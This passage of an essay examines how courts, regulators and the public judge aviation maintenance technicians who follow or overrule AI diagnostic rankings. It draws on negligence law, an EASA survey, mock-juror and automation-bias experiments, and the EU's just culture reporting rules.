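The technician in Jakarta had the least information to work with. The crew had not reported the most alarming symptoms, and Boeing's software did not display the alert that would have identified the sensor. The log did show that someone had replaced an angle-of-attack sensor the day before, and an experienced technician might have wondered whether the new problems were related. That would have been good fault-finding, but it is a lot to demand from someone whose messages all pointed to other faults.

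The technician in Denpasar has faced no known prosecution, while the one in Madrid spent years under investigation for a fault that two expert inquiries could not explain. Three accidents in different legal systems are too few to establish a rule, but in these cases a technician's legal risk seems to have depended more on where the aircraft crashed and who was still alive to be charged than on what the technician could have known.

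## How people judge a worker who followed or overruled a machine

The technicians in Madrid and Denpasar worked from manuals and ordinary tests. When a technician also has a machine's diagnosis, a court or licensing authority must decide whether the technician acted reasonably in following or overruling it. The court or authority will usually know that the repair failed, and either choice can look careless in hindsight.

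### Reasonable reliance

Negligence law usually compares a professional with a reasonably competent practitioner in the same circumstances. A mistake isn't always negligent, because competent people make them too. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes two American versions of the test for doctors. The traditional one asks what doctors customarily do, while some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would do. If courts applied the traditional test to technicians, one who replaced the part the AI ranked first could point out that every hangar does the same. A court using the newer test could still find that custom unreasonable.

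Under the Bolam test in English law, from a 1957 hospital case, professionals are generally not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have accepted what they did. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers with government backing, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Bolam test still applies to clinicians who use AI, and they need to understand the technology and use their own judgement. The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted earlier ones.

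American aviation law is stricter with technicians. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) hears appeals from pilots and mechanics who face losing their licences, and some argue "reasonable reliance", meaning they were entitled to trust a colleague. Shackelford's *A DOM's Reliance Upon Work Performed By Other Mechanics Results In Revocation*, a law firm's case note, describes a mechanic who became an air carrier's director of maintenance and signed a release for work others had done. The NTSB called reasonable reliance a narrow doctrine and rejected his defence because his new post made him responsible for ensuring the aircraft was airworthy before he signed.

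The D.C. Circuit's *Wayne C. Nutsch v. National Transportation Safety Board* explains that, for pilots, the defence works only if the duty belonged to another crew member. Because software can't hold a duty, a technician who trusted a ranking would, by analogy, have a better argument if the employer had given a named person, such as a diagnostics manager, the job of checking the ranking's accuracy.

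In *Tutt v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a federal appeals court upheld a finding against a mechanic who had cited sections of a repair manual in the log without reading or following them. A maintenance controller had accepted his method, but this did not excuse him. A technician who copied a manual reference from a language-model assistant without opening the manual would be in much the same position. If the manual does not cover a point, the NTSB expects mechanics to ask the FAA to approve their method.

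These cases concern licences, not compensation, and none involved AI. They suggest that a high ranking would be a poor excuse for skipping something the manual required, but they leave open what should happen to a technician who did everything the manual required and still got the diagnosis wrong.

### Two ways to look careless

Suppose 100 technicians see the list from the sensor case, its percentages are accurate, and each has time for only one repair. If they all replace the sensor, 40 will leave the real fault in place. If they all distrust the list and repair the wiring instead, 85 will leave the fault in place, including 60 who ignored a correct ranking. Following the list is the better policy, but after an accident, any of the 40 who replaced the sensor and missed the fault could appear to have followed the list without thinking.

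The law can create pressure both to use AI and to avoid it. According to 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*, the British taskforce's statement also covers potential liability for not using AI.

Hindsight makes the problem worse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. Jurors who are shown a broken wire could find it just as hard to excuse the technician who missed it, even if the wire gave normal readings on the night of the repair. A partial remedy would be to show the maintenance records to several experienced technicians, without telling them what happened next, and ask what they would have done.

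A technician with jacks and enough time faces less of a dilemma, because they can test the wiring instead of relying on the list.

### What aviation professionals told EASA

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports EASA's survey of 231 aviation professionals, which closed in January 2024. About 78 per cent had more than ten years' experience, 76 per cent worked directly with AI systems and 17 per cent worked in regulation. EASA circulated the survey among its AI community and online, so the sample was not random, and the published profile does not show how many respondents were technicians.

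All the scenarios were hypothetical. In the maintenance scenario, an aircraft has a new structural material that existing inspection methods can't assess. A drone scans the hull, and an AI system shows green if the structure is sound, red if it isn't, or amber if someone needs to inspect a section by hand. The respondent then has to sign that the aircraft is airworthy.

Of those who answered, 57.0 per cent were at least a bit comfortable with the automatic inspection, and 26.1 per cent were uncomfortable. EASA also asked whether they would accept relying on the result in a check they were responsible for. Support was lower, with 49.3 per cent of the 199 respondents leaning towards accepting and 35.2 per cent against. Personal responsibility may explain part of the drop, although the two questions differed in other ways.

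EASA asked the people who leaned against it to explain why. They were most often concerned about the effects on people, including where their own responsibility ended and the machine's began. One respondent was willing to sign that the automated check had taken place, but not for "the quality of the result". That is close to the American rule that a signature covers only the work performed. This position is reasonable for someone who sees a green light and has no other way to inspect the hull.

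In a separate air traffic control scenario, an AI controller automatically detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft, while a human planner coordinates traffic into and out of the sector. The AI controller fails and two aircraft come too close together, but nobody is hurt. Respondents chose one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable.

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
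| Human planner | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| Air navigation service provider | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Manufacturer of the AI controller | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Designer of the AI controller | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |

The service provider, roughly equivalent to the maintenance organisation, came first on both questions. But only the machine failed here, and the human planner had done nothing obviously wrong, whereas the technician in the sensor case chose a repair and signed for it. The maintenance scenario did not include a question about who should answer for a wrong green light, so the survey can't show whether aviation professionals would be as lenient towards a technician. Nearly all of them (98.3 per cent) wanted regulation to cover accountability for highly automated systems.

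### Mock jurors and a harmful dose

Experiments about doctors come closer to the technician's position, because the doctor has to decide whether to follow the machine. Tobia and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about a doctor who was treating a patient with ovarian cancer and received advice from an AI system. The system recommended either the standard drug dose or one five times as high, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

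In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with American and German adults and with German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor chose. Higher ratings mean people thought the decision was more reasonable.

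| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (1,356) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 (1,202) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 (248) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

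In 2020, Americans rated the same dose 1.22 points higher when the AI system had recommended it. Choosing the standard dose raised ratings by only 0.68 points. Tacconelli and colleagues rightly say that the pattern held up in 2023, but the AI system's agreement then raised ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in 2020. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the later study's different wording may have affected the ratings.

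The German doctors were more lenient overall. They found it about as reasonable to accept the AI system's advice when the dose was unusual as when it was standard, while both groups of lay people preferred the standard dose. If experienced technicians judge colleagues in the same way, an expert witness from the trade may be more forgiving than a passenger. However, the doctors all came from four academic hospitals, and their sample was smaller than planned.

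People generally judged a doctor who had accepted harmful advice less harshly than one who had rejected advice that would have avoided the harm. On that evidence, the technician in the sensor case made the choice lay people forgive most easily, which was to follow both the machine and the employer's usual procedure. Tobia and colleagues expect the legal incentive to accept AI advice to grow as its use becomes more common.

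Both studies used a single story. Their participants heard no expert witnesses, did not deliberate, and rated only the doctor. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021), a response by legal scholars, points out that liability is also likely to influence hospitals that adopt AI and developers that create it.

### Overruling a machine that was right

Bernstein and colleagues measured more directly how disagreeing with a machine counts against a worker. More than 1,300 members of the public considered two invented lawsuits against radiologists, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. Half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding,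 and nearly three-quarters did when the AI system had found it.

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. People might reasonably be harsher after a correct warning, since it gave the radiologist a reason to look again. But the weight a warning deserves depends on how often such warnings are wrong, and Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is always right.

Some participants also learned the system's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Among those told that the AI system had also missed the bleeding, support for the patient fell from half to a third with this information. The equivalent rate for the truck software was about 1.2 per cent of the weeks without a high-severity alert. A technician accused of missing a fault would want a court to hear such a rate, but can't provide it if the supplier never measured it.

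A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of work mattered. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed the same bleed despite a correct AI warning. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 participants (about 75 per cent) sided with the patient. That fell to 74 of 140 (53 per cent) when the radiologist had looked both before and after the warning.

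A technician could similarly write down the suspected cause before opening the ranking. This might make the decision look more careful, but it would not necessarily make it more accurate. In the experiment, the radiologist who looked twice missed the bleed both times. An employer that adopted the practice mainly for legal protection could improve its records without reducing the number of wrong repairs.

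Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists hesitate to disagree with AI because being wrong after doing so has serious consequences. Patients then go through unnecessary follow-up tests. In maintenance, the same fear could lead technicians to replace more working parts, because replacing a part the software identified as faulty is easier to defend than leaving it in place.

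### Drivers and automated cars

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) reports five studies of how people divide blame between a human and a machine that share control of a car. The studies used hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene, and either role could be filled by a human or a machine.

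If the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved, people mostly blamed the backup, whether human or machine. If the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the backup did nothing, both had made a mistake, and people blamed the human more. The gap in blame was about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two studies, but 2.6 points in the last study, which used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The bias appeared in all five studies but, judging by the last, it may be slight in the general population.

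A person's presence had a larger effect on how much people blamed the machine or its maker. In the second study, participants gave it 75.6 points of blame when the machine drove alone and 59.5 when it drove with a human backup. If this applies to hangars, a supplier benefits from having a technician in the process even when the technician has little chance to catch the error. Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone predicts the same result.

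In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), participants put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder to avoid. The AIHR experiments on human-AI teams suggest a similar pattern.

A technician who misses an error could be blamed more or less than a backup driver who does. The technician may have hours to catch it, while the driver has seconds to react, so the technician's miss is harder to excuse. But an intermittent fault may show no symptoms all night, which makes it harder to notice than a pedestrian in the road.

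### Colleagues, lay people and the law

Professionals disagree about who should bear the legal risk. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when an AI system caused harm, and 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Because the first figure records what respondents predicted and the second what they preferred, radiologists may expect a rule they consider unfair.

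Lay people tend to treat agreement with a machine as evidence of care, but American licensing cases depend more on whether the mechanic read the manual and did what it required. A technician who followed a ranking and skipped a required wiring test might therefore get sympathy from a jury and still lose their licence. A jury might also judge a technician harshly for overruling a ranking that turned out to be right, even if they did every required test and might keep their licence.

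Under the Bolam test, responsible colleagues could accept a technician's decision either to follow the machine or to overrule it. This seems fairer than looking only at whether the technician agreed with the machine, provided those colleagues consider what was known and possible at the time. The test is less helpful while the software is new and the profession has no settled view on when to trust it.

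None of these experiments asked people to judge a technician who had signed a release. People might judge such a technician more harshly, because signing explicitly certifies that the work was done properly, or more leniently if they learn how little time the technician had. Aviation inspectors, who can end a technician's career without a jury, might weigh the signature and the lack of time differently from passengers.

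Researchers could test this by giving the sensor case to technicians, inspectors and members of the public. They could vary whether the ranking was right, whether the technician followed it, and whether jacks were available. Some versions should end with a safe landing. If people called the same release reasonable after a safe landing and careless after a jammed nose gear, the difference would come from hindsight, which a licensing authority should try to disregard.

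## Does holding individuals to account reduce errors?

Supporters of individual accountability often argue that it makes technicians more careful. This could mean that technicians check a diagnosis more thoroughly when they expect to explain it, or that the threat of punishment makes maintenance safer. These claims need separate evidence, because technicians can explain a mistake without being punished for it, and fear of punishment can give them a reason to hide it.

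### Expecting to explain a decision

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on accountability and automation bias. It used a simulated flying task, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, an earlier report for NASA. Students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching several gauges and a map. An automated aid prompted them when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

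The NASA report gives error rates for 80 students, half of whom had the aid. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them even though the gauges or map contradicted them. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

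In the 2000 experiment, the researchers made some students accountable before they started. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. They checked the aid's advice more and made better decisions. Both kinds of accountability gave them a reason to look for the aid's mistakes, whereas a technician who mainly has to answer for late departures has a reason to spend less time checking.

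*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Their automated aid was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a game in which they shared resources with a software agent. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the others were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and how well they scored, but this may have been because only one group thought anyone was watching. Wilkins also points out that most experiments on accountability are short, so nobody knows how long the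 effect lasts, which matters for technicians who sign releases for decades.

The results for pilots are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable professional pilots were in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on performance. The study had only 25 participants, according to the list of experiments in Chugunova and Sele's *We and It* (2020), so it could have missed a modest benefit. Pilots already answer for their flights, so the researchers' instructions may also have added little. The same could be true of licensed technicians.

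However, some people felt more accountable than others regardless of their instructions. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that pilots and students who saw themselves as accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case reminding careless people that they are accountable might not reduce their errors.

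### A warning about errors and a reminder of responsibility

Kupfer and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 93 people, most of them students, acted as personnel managers. A dashboard rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and participants had up to ten minutes per job to choose the best five. Each set of ratings contained three deliberate errors. Two applicants who lacked an essential requirement scored too high, and one scored too low because the software did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' details.

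Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that AI had produced the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check. Another group read that data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Average | Basic description | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
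|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning significantly increased both measures of checking in the table, but the reminder did not. Neither significantly improved people's choices. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024), a popular summary, mistakenly reports that the warning led people to choose suitable candidates more often.

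For the second job, checking increased significantly only for the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which did not reveal the planted errors. Extra checking does little good if people look at the wrong evidence, as a technician in the sensor case would if they repeated the built-in test.

### Why the results differ

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability helps when people must answer for how they decide, but not when they must answer for the result. This doesn't fit the two experiments well, because Kupfer and colleagues' participants expected questions about their reasoning, while the students in the 2000 experiment benefited from having to answer for accuracy.

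What people knew about the software may be a better explanation. In the flying task, students knew that the aid made mistakes and which instruments would reveal them, so accountability gave them a reason to use that knowledge. In the dashboard experiment, the reminder of responsibility didn't suggest that the ratings might be wrong. No group received both the warning and the reminder, so the experiment can't show whether the reminder helps people who already know about the errors.

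Other differences could also matter. People in a laboratory usually expect someone to evaluate them, so even the group with the basic description may have felt accountable. The dashboard task was easy, and every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five, which left little room for improvement. The study was also small, so it may have failed to detect a real effect of the reminder. The margin of error for that effect runs from about four fewer detailed pages to eight more, which includes the seven-page increase from the warning.

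Kupfer and colleagues also describe an experiment with flight crews that supports the idea that knowledge matters. Participants who learned about automation bias did better than those who were only prompted to verify. Crews of two were as prone to the bias as people working alone.

An employer who wants better checking should therefore probably start by telling technicians about the software's errors, and give them time to act on what they learn. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead people to accept AI output routinely instead of scrutinizing it.

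### What just culture protects

None of these experiments tested the threat of losing a licence or going to prison. Such a threat might stop a technician from knowingly skipping a test and signing for it. It is much less likely to prevent a mistake the technician doesn't notice, such as misreading a value they have looked up.

Just culture treats these cases differently. In the EU it has a legal basis in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which covers the reporting of safety-related events in civil aviation. Under its definition, people should not face punishment for actions or decisions that are in keeping with their experience and training, but nobody should tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The main protections are:

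- Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of information in a report, whether they wrote it or appear in it.
- Nobody may use a report against these people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
- Member states must not start proceedings over an unintentional breach of the law that they know about only from a report.
- Authorities and organisations may not use reports to attribute blame or liability.

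The first three protections do not apply to wilful misconduct. They also do not apply when someone shows "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional care, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. This threshold is high, so a merely careless technician would normally keep the protections.

Criminal courts remain largely outside these rules. The ban on starting proceedings applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", so a prosecutor may still be able to charge someone who reported an honest mistake. Member states can extend the protection to criminal cases but do not have to. Aviation authorities and the justice system must agree in advance how to balance prosecutions against the need for safety information.

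The regulation has applied since November 2015, so it came too late for the technicians charged after the Spanair crash. It probably would not have prevented the charges anyway, because prosecutors learned about the release from the crash investigation, not from a voluntary report.

### Punishment, protection and reporting

The usual argument against punishing honest errors is that people will stop reporting them. In a review five years after the regulation entered into force, the European Commission credits it with more reports and more complete ones, but also describes difficulties in implementing the just culture provisions. This is weak evidence that protection encourages reporting, because the regulation also requires people to report certain events. A rise in reports also doesn't show that people are making fewer mistakes.

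In Denmark, a 2001 law gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from penalties when they reported incidents, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. An increase that large almost certainly reflects a change in reporting, not an increase in errors. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so fear of punishment may account for some of the rise. Controllers also differ from technicians in that radar may record a controller's mistake, while a technician's can stay hidden behind a panel for months.

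The Eastern Airlines case that Hobbs describes provides some evidence from maintenance. Disciplining mechanics after the earlier seal incidents clearly did not solve the problem, although there might have been more incidents without it.

Protection can encourage reporting only if staff believe in it. ATCEUC's *European Just Culture Declaration* asks organisations to compare their internal rules with how staff perceive just culture in practice. A technician who knows that the Helios engineer spent more than seven years under threat of prison may reasonably hesitate to report a mistake, even if the employer has promised protection.

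This evidence supports protecting people who report honest errors, but it doesn't establish how much protection improves safety. To measure that, researchers could follow similar workshops that change their disciplinary rules at different times. Besides reports, they would need to count repeat faults and "no fault found" removals, which can reveal errors that nobody has admitted.

### What victims are owed

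An injured passenger may see just culture as a way for professionals to protect one another. The confidentiality rules give some grounds for that suspicion, because access to Europe's central database is restricted and the annual safety reviews contain only aggregated, anonymous information. If technicians had reported the same wrong ranking five times before the accident in the sensor case, the passengers might never learn of those reports from either source.

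The passengers should at least learn what the technician, the maintenance organisation and the supplier did, and what each has changed. The maintenance organisation can explain this publicly without naming the technician or imposing a penalty. Withholding the explanation is harder to justify than withholding punishment, because passengers have little other way to know whether the danger remains.

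Gross negligence must have consequences. If a technician records ten gear cycles and runs none, the next technician may rely on the false record. Protecting the first technician from consequences would do little for honest reporting, and it would be unfair to colleagues who delayed a departure to run the test. The same standard should apply to a manager who knows that technicians have no jacks but tells them to record the test as complete.

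The harder question is who decides whether an error was grossly negligent. An employer might exaggerate a technician's fault to protect itself, or minimise it to avoid an investigation. Under the European Union regulation, organisations write their own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, but each member state must name a body to which staff can report violations. Victims have just as strong an interest in an independent decision, and a criminal court can provide one when there is serious evidence of gross negligence.

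### Reporting a wrong output across a fleet

A diagnostic system can repeat the same mistake wherever it is used, so one technician's report can help many others. Suppose chafing in a particular wire causes 25 warnings a year across a supplier's customers, the system always lists the sensor as the most likely cause, and the supplier investigates after three reports. If technicians report half of these cases, the third report will arrive after about six cases, or three months. If they report one in twenty, it will arrive after about 60 cases, or nearly two and a half years.

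When technicians don't report a wrong repair, the diagnostic software can also get worse, because the supplier may train the next version on a record in which that repair appears to have worked.

EU aviation already has a way to share such information. When an organisation identifies a safety risk while analysing a report, it must send the authority any preliminary results within 30 days, and EASA has access to reports from across the EU. But a technician who catches a wrong ranking before release might not have to report it. Even a detailed report may not reach the supplier, because only certain outside parties can request information from the database of reports, and it is unclear whether a company that sells ground-based software would qualify.

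A more direct way to get the software corrected would be a contract that requires the maintenance organisation to send the supplier every confirmed wrong ranking. The supplier does not need the technician's name to make the correction.

### Whether following an approved tool is an honest error

If a technician follows an approved ranking, completes the approved test and records both truthfully, a wrong diagnosis is usually an honest error. The decision was in keeping with the technician's training, which is the standard in the EU definition.

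Approval of the tool doesn't excuse everything a technician does with it. Failing to check readily accessible evidence may be negligent, but just culture can still protect a technician who was ordinarily negligent. A technician who sees a reading that plainly indicates a broken wire and signs off anyway is closer to disregarding an obvious risk. If the reading was ambiguous and the tool's ranking had a good record, following the ranking might have been reasonable.

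If the screen showed a 60 per cent likelihood that the sensor was at fault, a prosecutor could argue that the technician had been warned of an obvious 40 per cent risk that the fault lay elsewhere. The technician could reply that the employer knew about such figures and still accepted the built-in test. This would be a strong reply unless the technician had a specific reason to distrust the test. Employers could prevent much of this argument by setting a figure below which technicians must run a further test.

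Technicians who overrule the ranking need the same protection. For example, a technician might repair the wiring because the warning keeps clearing by itself, but the sensor turns out to be at fault. If the employer punishes that mistake but excuses everyone who follows the software, it will lose the independent check it expects technicians to provide.

Automatic logs may also weaken the protection for people who report. The ban on starting proceedings covers unintentional breaches that authorities know about only from a report. If the diagnostic system also logs that a technician never opened the wiring data, an authority could learn of the breach from the log. Employers can't stop authorities from using such evidence, but they can promise not to search the logs for grounds to discipline someone who has reported an honest error. EASA's 2026 advice to consider whether the human role is realistic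 would also help, because a log showing that a technician skipped the wiring data is weak evidence of carelessness if they had four aircraft to release that night.
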